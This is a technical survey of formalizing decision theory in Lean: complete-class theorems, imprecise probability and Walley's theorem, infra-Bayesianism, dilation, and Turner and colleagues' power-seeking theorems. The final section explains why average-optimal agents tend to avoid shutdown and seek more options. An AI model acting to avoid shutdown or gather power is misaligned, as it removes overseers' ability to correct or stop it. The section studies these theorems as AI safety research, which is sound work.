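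**Limits of priors.** Shrinking ε gives a sequence of priors. If the parameter space is compact, so is the set of priors, and Mathlib also has this result. If the risks are also continuous, the admissible rule is Bayes for any limit of the sequence. On the whole real line there may be no limit, because the probability can escape to infinity, as it does for the normal priors when K grows. Mathlib's *Tight sets of measures* defines tightness, the condition that rules this out.

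If the parameter space is compact, we can also avoid putting a topology on the rules. Sion's theorem needs only one of its two sets to be compact, and the set of priors can be that set. The rules enter F only through their risk functions, which are continuous on the parameter space and so already belong to a vector space in Mathlib. The theorem then directly gives a prior for which the admissible rule is Bayes. This version looks feasible now, since the remaining work is mostly to place the priors in a real vector space. It doesn't show that the Bayes rules form a complete class, which still requires some compactness of the rules.

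### Infinitesimal weights

Duanmu and Roy avoid these conditions with nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every positive real number) and infinitely large numbers. They call a rule extended admissible if no other rule is better by a fixed margin at every parameter. They prove that a rule with finite risks is extended admissible exactly when its average risk under some nonstandard prior is within an infinitesimal of the minimum. In the normal example, K can be infinitely large, and the average risk of X then exceeds the minimum by the infinitesimal 1/(K + 1).

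Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) show in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that, when the available rules form a convex set, a rule is admissible if and only if no ordinary rule has a lower average risk under some nonstandard prior that gives every ordinary parameter positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. In the squared-error example, let θ = 1 have infinitesimal weight ε. Naming an ordinary number y instead of 0 raises the average loss by y(y − 2ε), which is positive for every ordinary y > 0, so naming 0 is the best ordinary rule.

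The proof needs a nonstandard model in which the whole parameter space lies inside a set that behaves like a finite one. Building such a model in Lean would be a substantial project, but the result has an equivalent form without infinitesimals. A rule is admissible exactly when, for any finite list of rival rules and any finite list of parameters, some prior with finite support gives all those parameters positive weight and makes the rule at least as good as each rival. For example, against the rivals 0.1 and 0.5, naming 0 is best if θ = 1 has weight 0.05. Smaller rivals require smaller weights, and an infinitesimal weight works for all of them at once. The equivalent form is easier to formalize because Duanmu and colleagues prove the main step without infinitesimals.

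Duanmu and Roy also state in their introduction that, for bounded risks, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for a finitely additive prior. Copying this sentence into Lean would give a false statement, because the agent certain that θ = 0 is a counterexample. They also quote an older theorem by Heath and Sudderth, which avoids the problem by using extended admissibility instead.

### What the theorem supports about agents

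In a finite problem, an agent whose rule isn't Bayes for any prior could do better in some state without doing worse in any other. This result also supports updating on evidence, because a Bayes rule minimizes expected loss under the posterior after every signal that has positive probability. But the theorem assumes a lot about the agent and its problem.

The agent must be able to randomize. In an example from abramdemski, three actions have utilities (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. No prior makes the first action best, but neither of the other two dominates it. Choosing between those two with a fair coin does dominate it, because the expected utility is 5.5 in each world.

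The theorem also covers only one decision problem at a time. The agent in the earlier example pays £0.60 for a ticket on A and £0.60 for a ticket on not-A. Each purchase is admissible on its own, and the two are Bayes for different priors. Refusing both dominates buying both only when we treat the purchases as a single decision. To conclude that an agent has one prior for everything, we would have to put all its choices into one very large decision problem.

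The fixed statistical model is a bigger assumption, because it gives the agent some probabilities from the start. abramdemski proposes removing it by making the signal's errors part of the world. The signal example then has four worlds, one for each combination of θ and the signal. If the agent guesses 1 with probability g after a given signal, its expected loss is g in one of the two worlds with that signal and 1 − g in the other. Every rule's losses over the four worlds therefore add up to 2, so no rule dominates another. Without the model, the theorem excludes nothing in this example, because every rule is admissible and Bayes for the uniform prior, even the rule that guesses the opposite of the signal.

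The loss function is fixed as well. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that this theorem, or any of the others usually cited, shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility must pursue dominated strategies. That is right for agents in general. The complete-class theorem starts from a numerical loss for every action in every state, and an agent that can't compare some outcomes has no such loss function. abramdemski sketches a way to derive the losses from the agent's preferences within each world, using weakened von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but this still assumes that the agent can rank its options within each world.

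## What would it take to add imprecise probability to a proof library?

The Dutch-book and complete-class theorems both lead to an agent with a single probability measure, whereas imprecise probability represents belief by a set of them. Its central result, Peter Walley's lower envelope theorem, already has a Lean proof for finitely many states, but under a different name and in a mathematical finance library. The general theorem follows quickly from tools in Mathlib, though web searches in December 2026 found no formal proof of it.

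### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If b is the probability of drawing black, the probabilities of red, black and yellow are (⅓, b, ⅔ − b), where b can be anything from 0 to ⅔. (Strictly, b is a multiple of 1/90, but filling in the gaps doesn't change the minimum or maximum of any expected value.) These measures form a credal set, a closed convex set of probability measures that represents uncertain belief.

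The lower probability of an event is its least probability over the credal set, and the upper probability is its greatest. Black and yellow each have lower probability 0 and upper probability ⅔. "Black or yellow" has probability ⅔ under every measure, so lower probabilities are not additive.

Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that many people would rather have a £1 ticket on red than on black, but would rather have one on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability measure fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. An agent who compares lower probabilities has both preferences, because red has a lower probability of ⅓ and black has 0, while "black or yellow" has ⅔ and "red or yellow" has ⅓.

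### Lower previsions and coherence

A gamble is a bounded function f from states to payoffs, measured in utility. The lower prevision L(f) is the supremum of the prices the agent will pay for f. Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the agent will pay any price below L(f), but the theory leaves open whether it will pay L(f) itself. The upper prevision U(f) is the infimum of the prices at which the agent will sell f, and U(f) = −L(−f) because selling f amounts to buying −f. De Finetti's agent buys and sells at the same price. In the urn example, a cautious agent pays nothing for a ticket on black and sells one only for £⅔ or more.

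Prices are coherent if, for any gambles f₀, …, fₙ (repeats allowed) and any whole number m ≥ 0,

sup over ω of { Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − m[f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from 1 to n. The case m = 0 says that no set of purchases leads to a sure loss. The other cases say that the agent's prices for some gambles never commit it to paying more than L(f₀) for f₀.

Suppose an agent will pay up to £0.30 for a ticket on red and £0.20 for one on black, but only £0.40 for one on "red or black". It faces no sure loss, but the £0.40 limit is incoherent because the agent is willing to pay £0.50 for the first two tickets, which together have the same payoff as the third.

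If the agent prices every gamble, coherence reduces to three conditions, which a Lean definition could simply list:

- L(f) ≥ inf f;
- L(λf) = λL(f) for every λ > 0;
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

Defining L only for events, as probability theory does, loses information. For example, in the triangle of probability vectors with corners (0, ⅓, ⅔), (⅔, 0, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔, 0), each state's probability ranges from 0 to ⅔. It has the same range in the larger set of all probability vectors with no entry above ⅔, so every event has the same lower probability in both sets. But a gamble that pays £2, £0 and £1 in the three states has lower prevision £⅔ over the triangle and only £⅓ over the larger set, which also contains (0, ⅔, ⅓).

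The library should also avoid defining prices as precise when they are coherent both as buying prices and as selling prices. Miranda gives four gambles on five states, all with price 0, that meet both conditions. But an agent who buys the first two and sells the other two loses 1 in every state. The condition for buying prices doesn't rule out this combination because it compares purchases with sales of only one gamble at a time.

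Natural extension works out what the agent's existing prices imply for a new gamble:

N(f) = sup over gᵢ and λᵢ ≥ 0 of inf over ω of { f(ω) − Σ λᵢ[gᵢ(ω) − L(gᵢ)] },

where the gᵢ are gambles the agent has already priced. Suppose the agent will pay £⅓ for a ticket on red and £⅔ for one on "black or yellow". Someone offers a gamble that pays £3 on red, £1 on black and £2 on yellow. It pays at least as much as £1 plus two tickets on red, so the agent should be willing to pay £1 + 2 × £⅓ = £5/3. No combination of its prices justifies more.

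### Walley's theorem

A linear prevision T is a pricing rule for all gambles with T(f + g) = T(f) + T(g) and T(f) ≥ inf f. It is the expectation under some finitely additive probability. Let M(L) be the set of linear previsions with T(f) ≥ L(f) for every gamble f that the agent has priced. Walley's theorem states that L is coherent exactly when

L(f) = min { T(f) : T in M(L) }

for each of these gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* to its entry on imprecise probability describes this as an analogue of de Finetti's theorem for agents who may refuse both to buy and to sell at a given price.

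Checking that a minimum of linear previsions is coherent is easy. For the converse, coherent prices agree with their natural extension, so we can assume that L is defined on every gamble. For each gamble g, the proof then finds a member of M(L) that gives g the price L(g).

1. By coherence, U(f + h) ≤ U(f) + U(h), and U(λf) = λU(f) for λ > 0.
2. On multiples of g, define T(tg) = tL(g). Then T ≤ U there. For t ≥ 0 this holds because L(g) + L(−g) ≤ L(0) = 0, and for t < 0 the two sides are equal.
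3. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends T to a linear function on all gambles, still with T ≤ U.
4. Applying this to −f gives T(f) ≥ L(f) ≥ inf f. So T is in M(L), and T(g) = L(g).

Mathlib's Hahn–Banach theorem covers step 3, so this proof should be short in Lean. It doesn't use compactness, and it doesn't use measures if the formalizer defines linear previsions as functions on gambles. The formalizer can use Mathlib's bounded continuous functions as the space of gambles by giving the states the discrete topology.

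Connecting the theorem to measures means identifying T with a finitely additive probability. This requires a theory of integration for such probabilities, which is also missing for Savage's theorem. Using Mathlib's countably additive measures instead would make the theorem about L false. Suppose the states are the whole numbers and L(f) is the lim inf of f(n) as n grows. This L is coherent, but every T in M(L) gives each number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1, so none of them comes from a countably additive measure.

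One of two ways to get countable additivity is to assume a continuity condition called the Fatou property. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) quotes this condition as one under which countably additive measures suffice. For lower previsions, it roughly requires that if bounded gambles fₙ converge to f, then L(f) is at least the lim sup of L(fₙ). The lim inf example fails this condition. If fₙ pays 1 on every number from n upward and 0 below n, then L(fₙ) = 1 for every n, but the gambles converge to f = 0, so L(f) = 0.

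The other way is to use a compact metric space of states and only continuous gambles. The Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, which is in Mathlib, then turns every linear prevision into an ordinary probability measure. This suits infra-Bayesianism, whose theorems usually assume such a space.

Walley's theory also matches each coherent L with exactly one closed convex set of linear previsions. "Closed" refers to the weak-star topology, in which Tₙ converges to T if Tₙ(f) converges to T(f) for every gamble f. The set of all linear previsions is compact in this topology by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, which Mathlib has, so for each gamble f, T(f) attains a minimum as T ranges over any closed set of linear previsions. A formalizer would also have to show that, for any closed convex set of linear previsions and any linear prevision outside it, some gamble separates the two.

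### The finite case

With finitely many states and priced gambles g₁, …, gₖ, Walley's theorem becomes linear programming. M(L) is the set of probability vectors p with p·gᵢ ≥ L(gᵢ) for every i, and the lower expectation of f is the minimum of p·f over this set. The dual problem is to maximize μ subject to

f(ω) − μ ≥ Σ λᵢ[gᵢ(ω) − L(gᵢ)] for every ω, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Its value is the natural extension N(f). By Bei and colleagues' strong duality theorem, the two are equal whenever M(L) is nonempty. By Farkas' lemma, M(L) is empty exactly when the prices allow a sure loss. So a program can test coherence by checking that M(L) is nonempty and then solving k minimization problems, one for each gᵢ, to confirm that its minimum over M(L) is L(gᵢ). Škulj (2025) notes in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that the lower expectations of all f together also determine the credal set uniquely.

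The obvious Lean notation for this minimum, `⨅ p ∈ M, E p f`, is wrong. It stands for an infimum over all p of an inner infimum over proofs that p ∈ M. If p is outside M, there are no such proofs, and Mathlib defines the infimum of an empty set of real numbers as 0. So unless M contains every p, each nonnegative gamble gets the value 0, including the one worth £5/3 above. Taking `sInf` of the set of expectations over M avoids this.

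Calculations done on paper can also be wrong. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) bounds a conditional probability over four distributions on [0, 1]. Two of these, Beta(2, 5) and Beta(5, 2), are mirror images, and the events are symmetric about ½, so both must give the same probabilities, but the paper prints different ones. With the correct values, the lower bound falls from the printed 0.371 to about 0.217, so the printed figure is not a lower bound.

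### Formal work under other names

A risk measure ρ assigns a number to each possible loss. It is coherent if a larger loss never has lower risk, adding a constant c to a loss adds c to its risk, multiplying a loss by λ > 0 multiplies its risk by λ, and the risk of two losses combined is never more than the sum of their risks. Such a ρ is an upper prevision for losses, so L(f) = −ρ(−f) is a coherent lower prevision.

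Coelho proves that, on a finite state space, every coherent risk measure ρ is the supremum of expected loss over a set of probability vectors. The losses with ρ ≤ 0 form a closed convex cone. If ρ(X) > b, then X − b lies outside the cone, so the separation theorem gives a probability vector under which X has expected loss above b and every loss in the cone has expected loss at most 0. The result is Walley's theorem for agents who price every gamble. To finish the translation, a formalizer would need to match the axioms and show that some vector attains the supremum. Neither step should take long.

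According to the library's *formal-mathfin* page in the Reservoir registry, Lean's comparator checks this theorem against a separate statement file, which also includes an example that satisfies the assumptions.

Coelho's library covers natural extension less fully. The closest counterpart to natural extension in finance is the superhedging price, the lowest cost of a portfolio that pays at least as much as a given claim. Coelho proves that no fair pricing measure values the claim above this cost, but has not formalized the theorem that the highest value under these measures equals the cost. Bei and colleagues' duality theorem could provide the missing result in the finite case.

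Some popular risk measures, such as value at risk, have no credal set. The 5% value at risk is the smallest amount that a loss exceeds with probability at most 5%. Suppose two independent loans each lose £100 with probability 4%. Each has value at risk 0, but the probability that at least one loses money is 7.84%, so the pair has value at risk £100. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (2025) notes that value at risk satisfies the condition on combined losses for certain families of distributions, so a formal theorem has to specify the family.

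The other relevant Lean project comes from program semantics. A program that flips coins and also makes unspecified choices has a set of possible output distributions. Reservoir's *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain* describes a library of such sets, which draws on work by Zilberstein and colleagues. Each set is nonempty, convex, closed and up-closed. In constructions of this type, up-closure concerns programs that may run forever. If all the distributions are over finished runs, up-closure adds nothing, and a credal set is a special case.

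The convex powerdomain library also includes a proof that these sets form a monad, so one can run a second program on the uncertain output of a first. A theory of agents could reuse this result to model several steps in an uncertain environment. But the library's description doesn't mention lower expectations, conditioning or an envelope theorem, so a formalizer would have to add them.

Rocq has a formal theory of belief functions, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. A belief function is built from masses that are assigned to sets of states and add up to 1. In Ellsberg's urn, {red} has mass ⅓ and {black, yellow} has mass ⅔. The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets inside it, so black gets 0 and "black or yellow" gets ⅔. *Bel-Games* (Pomeret-Coquot, Fargier and Martin-Dorel, 2023) formalizes belief functions with finite support, uses them to extend Bayesian games, and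 gives three proofs that the extended games reduce to games without uncertainty. Rocq's *package coq-belgames* (2023) requires a version of Coq below 8.17, but Pomeret-Coquot, Martin-Dorel and Fargier have since extended the code in a repository that supports later versions and offers reusable definitions of masses and capacities.

A capacity v gives the empty event 0, the certain event 1 and a larger event at least as much as a smaller one. The Choquet integral of a nonnegative gamble f is ∫ v(f ≥ t) dt, over t from 0 upward. For the gamble that pays £3, £1 and £2 in Ellsberg's urn, the integral is 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ = 5/3, the same as the natural extension. The two agree for all belief functions, but not for all credal sets. For the triangle above, the Choquet integral is £⅓ but the true lower prevision is £⅔, so a library built on capacities would be too narrow.

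The term "capacity" also has a second meaning in Lean. *zetesis-puremath Blueprint* defines a Choquet capacity by monotonicity and two continuity conditions, for use in proofs about analytic sets. Complete ignorance about a point in [0, 1] gives lower probability 1 to the whole interval and 0 to every proper subset. This lower probability fails one of the continuity conditions, because the sets {0} ∪ [1/n, 1] all have lower probability 0 but grow to fill the interval.

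The December 2026 searches found no Choquet integral in any proof assistant, and no theory of credal sets or belief functions in Mathlib, Isabelle's core library or the AFP. The searches could have missed work on program semantics that uses worst-case expectations under another name.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Bayesian learning theory usually assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. This is implausible for an AI system whose environment contains people, other AI systems and itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second bit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the others. Its credal set contains every probability distribution under which those bits are certain to be 0. The agent chooses the policy with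 the best worst-case expected reward over the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the policy's expected reward is at least that worst-case value.

Representing beliefs by a credal set alone causes trouble when the agent updates. Suppose the agent will learn whether a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. It wins £1 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise it bets on red or black and wins £1 if the bet is correct. In advance, planning to bet on black has a worst-case expected value of £⅔, and planning to bet on red has £⅓. But if the agent conditions every measure in the set on "not yellow", the probability of black ranges from 0 to ⅔ and that of red from ⅓ to 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches from its planned bet on black to red.

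Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by adding a constant to each measure. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) implements a version in which an a-measure is a pair (λμ, c), where μ is a probability measure on histories and λ and c are nonnegative numbers. The value of an a-measure for a reward function f is λE_μ[f] + c. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets some further conditions, and its lower expectation is the infimum of their values. If every λ is 1 and every c is 0, this is the lower expectation over a credal set.

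When the agent observes an event A, the update changes each a-measure (m, c), where m = λμ, to

(m restricted to A, c + ∫ g dm over the complement of A),

where g is the reward the agent would have received if A had not happened. In the urn, A is "not yellow" and g is 1, so the measure with parameter b gets the constant ⅔ − b. Betting on black is then worth b + (⅔ − b) = ⅔ under every measure. Betting on red is worth ⅓ + (⅔ − b), which is ⅓ in the worst case. The agent keeps to its plan.

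In general, the updated value of f equals the original value of the plan that yields f on A and g elsewhere. Dynamic consistency requires this equality, which can be proved with one line of algebra per a-measure. The theory then rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Rescaling is impossible if these two rewards had the same value beforehand, so a formal theorem has to exclude that case. The definition would still compile in Lean, where division by zero returns 0. A formal update also needs g as an input, unlike Mathlib's conditional probability, which depends only on the measure and the event.

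With these definitions in place, at least one basic learning theorem looks easy to formalize. Suppose an agent has a countable list of hypotheses, and losses lie between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis has a positive prior weight and assigns a credal set to every policy. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest that any policy can achieve. If there is a sequence of policies, one for each time horizon, whose regret tends to 0 under every hypothesis as the horizon grows, then the regret of policies that minimize the prior-weighted average of worst-case expected losses also tends to 0 under every hypothesis.

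To prove this, we can split the list, for any ε > 0, so that the hypotheses in the tail have total weight below ε/2. They contribute less than ε/2 to the first family's average regret, and the finitely many other hypotheses eventually contribute less than ε/2 in total. The minimizing policies' average regret is no higher, so it tends to 0. Since every weight is positive and no regret is negative, their regret under each hypothesis also tends to 0.

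### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. With a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems, as it should.

In another test, one arm paid £1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chose new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least £0.40. Its regret was at most 0.3 per round, compared with up to 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, as the paper acknowledges.

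The agent also did well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put £10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing £1. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full reward table and the predictor's accuracy α, so it had nothing to learn and the test concerns only its decision rule. The agent took only the closed box when α was above 55%, which maximizes its expected reward, since 10α > 1 + 10(1 − α) exactly when α > 0.55.

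The most informative experiment used two arms that paid 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The published regrets correspond to a 1% chance of that loss per pull, over 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent used the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky. The table gives results for the agents that always chose the arm with the highest value.

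| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without needing a good prior. But it did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, and in mostly safe worlds its regret was close to 40, the maximum, which results from pulling the worse arm in all 100 rounds.

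The paper's title claims more than this comparison supports, because the losing Bayesian's prior was off by a factor of 99. If an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often and assigns probability α to a risky world, that arm's expected value is 0.7 − 10α, which is below the other arm's 0.3 whenever α exceeds 4%. A Bayesian with only moderate concern about traps would therefore be cautious too.

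### Dilation and sequential choice

The best-known objection to imprecise belief is dilation, where learning the answer to a question makes an agent's beliefs less precise whatever the answer is. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) discusses it alongside other puzzles about updating sets of probabilities. Suppose a fair coin lands heads with probability ½, and an independent event R has an unknown probability q between 0 and 1. The agent learns whether "heads" and R have the same truth value. The probability of heads becomes q if they do and 1 − q if they don't, so in both cases it can be anything from 0 to 1.

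This can make free information harmful. Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays £1 on heads, which it values at £0.50, and can swap it for £0.45 after hearing some news. If it conditions each of its probability measures on the news and values the ticket by the lowest resulting expectation, the ticket is then worth £0 to it, so it will swap whatever it hears. It would therefore pay in advance to avoid hearing the news.

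One reply is that dilation is reasonable, because the news ties the coin to an event about which the agent knows nothing. That explains the belief but not the bad trade. The infra-Bayesian update prevents the trade. If the agent plans to keep the ticket in both cases, then after either piece of news, keeping it still has a worst-case value of £0.50, compared with £0.225 for swapping. But the agent's choice then depends on what it would have received if the news had been different. This resembles the resolute choice that protects agents from money pumps, and critics can object that events that didn't happen shouldn't matter.

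Adam Elga raised a different objection, about bets offered in sequence. Bet A loses £10 if an event H occurs and wins £15 otherwise. Bet B wins £15 if H occurs and loses £10 otherwise. Taking both bets wins £5 for certain. If the probability of H ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, each bet alone has a worst-case expected value of −£7.50, so a cautious agent may refuse both. An agent with a precise probability would accept at least one, since the two expected values add up to £5.

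An agent that knows both offers are coming can avoid this. Once it holds A, adding B raises its worst case from −£7.50 to £5, so it will accept B. It foresees this, so it also accepts A. The objection still applies to an agent that evaluates each offer in isolation or doesn't expect the second one.

The outcome also depends on the choice rule, which a credal set doesn't determine. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several rules, including one that ranks f above g only if L(f − g) > 0. In Ellsberg's urn, this rule ranks neither a ticket on red nor a ticket on black above the other, because either can be better by £⅓ on average. The worst-case rule ranks red above black. A library should therefore define beliefs and choice rules separately, so that a theorem about one rule can't be mistaken for a theorem about imprecise belief in general.

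## What would machine-checking the power-seeking theorems need?

Many arguments about the risks of AI rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as money or staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved versions of this thesis for Markov decision processes (MDPs). Roughly, most ways of assigning rewards to states favor the choice that leaves an agent with more options.

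Brief searches in December 2026 found no formal proof of these theorems. The simplest one should be easy to add to Lean, since its proof uses little more than finite sets, permutations and averages. The results about shutdown would take more work to formalize, because they concern the limit in which the agent becomes perfectly patient.

### Power as average optimal value

The MDPs in these theorems have finitely many states and actions. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and a reward function R gives each state a number. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

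Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its visit distribution f, which lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state from a starting state s. The policy's value is the sum of f(x)R(x) over all states x, where R(x) is the reward at x. This separates what the agent can do (the set of available visit distributions) from what it wants (the rewards). The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy achieves from s.

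They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can go left to a state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction D, from which it moves to B or C and stays there. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, A has POWER ½, the mean of one reward, and D has POWER ⅔, the mean of the larger of two rewards.

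A different distribution can reverse this. If only A ever carries a reward, A has more POWER than D. Turner and colleagues therefore count permutations. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions obtained by permuting its rewards among the states. They write X ≥most Y if, in every orbit, X > Y for at least as many members as Y > X. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions.

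Let A, B and C have the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order. An agent maximizing its long-run average reward should go left only if A has reward 3. That happens in two of the six orders, and going right is optimal in the other four.

### The proof

Let φ be the permutation that swaps the rewards of A and B. Let m_A(r) and m_D(r) be the best long-run reward available from A and from D under the reward function r. The proof that D has at least as much POWER as A for most permutations has four steps.

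1. φ moves A's reward to B, which the agent can reach from D. So m_A(r) ≤ m_D(φr).
2. Applying step 1 to φr gives m_A(φr) ≤ m_D(r), because swapping twice changes nothing.
3. If r favors A, so that m_D(r) < m_A(r), then m_A(φr) ≤ m_D(r) < m_A(r) ≤ m_D(φr). So φr favors D.
4. φ sends different reward functions to different reward functions. At least as many members of the orbit therefore favor D as favor A.

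The same argument works for distributions, using expectations. In general, the theorem requires an involution (a permutation that is its own inverse) that maps every visit distribution available from the first state to one available from the second. Turner and colleagues then say that the second state's set of distributions "contains a copy" of the first's.

One swap guarantees only that at least as many orders favor D as favor A. In the example, we can also swap A with C. Together, the two swaps send the two orders that favor A to four different orders that favor D, which gives the full four-to-two count.

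A formalizer should keep this theorem separate from the one about which actions are optimal, because an action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal less often. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one action leads to POWER ¾ but is optimal with probability ⅓, while another leads to POWER ⅔ and is optimal with probability ⅔. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so a few very good outcomes can raise it.

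### Patience and shutdown

Turner and colleagues' theorem about actions has a version for every discount rate, but it doesn't apply to this example. It requires a copy to match step by step, but the agent reaches A after one step and B or C only after two.

The conclusion is also false here. Let γ = ½, and give the five states (including the starting state) the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000 in some order. Going left is better if A's reward exceeds the average of D's reward and the better of B's and C's. Since each penalty is at least ten times the next smaller one, going left is worse exactly when A's penalty is larger than both D's and the smaller of B's and C's. This happens in 50 of the 120 permutations, so going left is better in the other 70. For any discount rate below 1, sufficiently extreme rewards produce the same count. Adding a waiting state before A would restore the symmetry,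 and the theorem would then apply at every discount rate.

Timing doesn't matter to agents that maximize average reward, and for these agents Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable theorem. The theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome is the share of time the agent spends in each state. If one set contains a copy of another, and no other relevant outcome shares a state with either, then the larger set contains an optimal outcome for at least as many permutations as the smaller one does.

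It follows that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a single terminal state and the agent can reach several other states where it could stay forever. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Surviving is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

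In the example, if the rewards are all different, the four-to-two result also holds for discount rates close enough to 1. How close depends on the rewards. If a formalizer wrote "there is a discount rate that works for all reward functions" instead of "for each reward function there is a discount rate that works", the statement would be false.

In the philosophical critique *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) overlooks this limit by claiming that the discounted theorem ranks entering a room above shutting down at every discount rate in one of Turner and colleagues' environments. The theorem doesn't apply there because the agent shuts down in one step but needs two to reach a place in the room where it can stay. The mistake doesn't weaken Thorstad's critique, since it makes the theorem look stronger than it is.

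### What the libraries already have

Zhang lists several formal developments on MDPs in Isabelle and Rocq. They prove that standard algorithms such as value iteration and policy iteration compute an optimal policy when the MDP is known. The Rocq development is CertRL, by Vajjha's team.

Lean has finite MDPs in Zhang's reinforcement learning code and Garg's shared probability code. *Game Theory in Lean4* has stochastic games, of which an MDP is the one-player case. It also has discounted sums, in a module that doesn't depend on any game definitions. Its core excludes probability distributions over infinite plays, but the power-seeking theorems don't need them, because the expected visits at time t come from multiplying by the transition matrix t times.

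| Ingredient | Existing formal work | Work left in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Finite MDPs | Isabelle; CertRL in Rocq; Zhang and Garg in Lean | Routine |
| Discounted visits and values | Matrices and infinite sums in Mathlib; *Game Theory in Lean4* | Routine |
| A policy that is optimal from every state | Isabelle; CertRL | Routine, using Banach's fixed point theorem |
| Permutations and orbits | Group actions in Mathlib | Routine |
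| Distributions over reward functions | Measures in Mathlib | Routine |
| The limit as γ approaches 1 | Polynomials, determinants and limits in Mathlib | A moderate amount of new proof |
| POWER, "contains a copy" and "most" | None found | New definitions |

The existing definitions need some adaptation, because Zhang's rewards depend on the state and the action, while Turner and colleagues permute rewards that depend only on the state. The theorem about actions needs the third row of the table, but the POWER theorem doesn't, because the definition of POWER takes a maximum over finitely many policies, which always exists.

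To take the limit as γ approaches 1, Turner and colleagues use the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two policies can therefore switch order only finitely often, so for each reward function the set of optimal policies stops changing before γ reaches 1. They then consider the probability that the set still changes somewhere between γ and 1. That event is a union over uncountably many discount rates, so a formalizer would have to prove separately that it is measurable. The dominated convergence theorem, which is in Mathlib, avoids this problem. For each reward function, whether an action is optimal eventually stops changing as γ approaches 1, so the probability that it is optimal converges.

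### Definitions that could go wrong

Copying the formula for POWER into Lean would give every state POWER 0 at γ = 1, because the factor (1 − γ)/γ is then 0 and Lean assigns the value 0 to infinite sums that don't converge. The theorem that states with more options have at least as much POWER would be trivially true in that case. The definition at γ = 1 has to be a limit, as it is in the paper by Turner and colleagues, which also restricts POWER to distributions with bounded rewards. A formal version needs this hypothesis or a similar one to ensure that the expectation exists.

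The symbol ≥most stands for a majority vote among permutations, and majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three permutations rank three quantities as X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. A prover therefore can't validly chain ≥most comparisons as it would ordinary inequalities.

One of Turner and colleagues' lemmas is false as printed. It assumes that whenever a reward distribution in a given set makes a quantity f₁ smaller than another quantity f₂, some fixed permutation reverses the comparison. It concludes that f₁ ≥most f₂. But a distribution's orbit may contain members outside the set, which the assumption does not cover. For example, let the set contain only the reward function with 3 at A, 2 at B and 1 at C, and let f₁ and f₂ be the long-run rewards of going left and right. Left is better for this reward function, so the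 assumption holds vacuously. The lemma then implies that left is better in at least as many of the six reward orders as right, but right is better in four.

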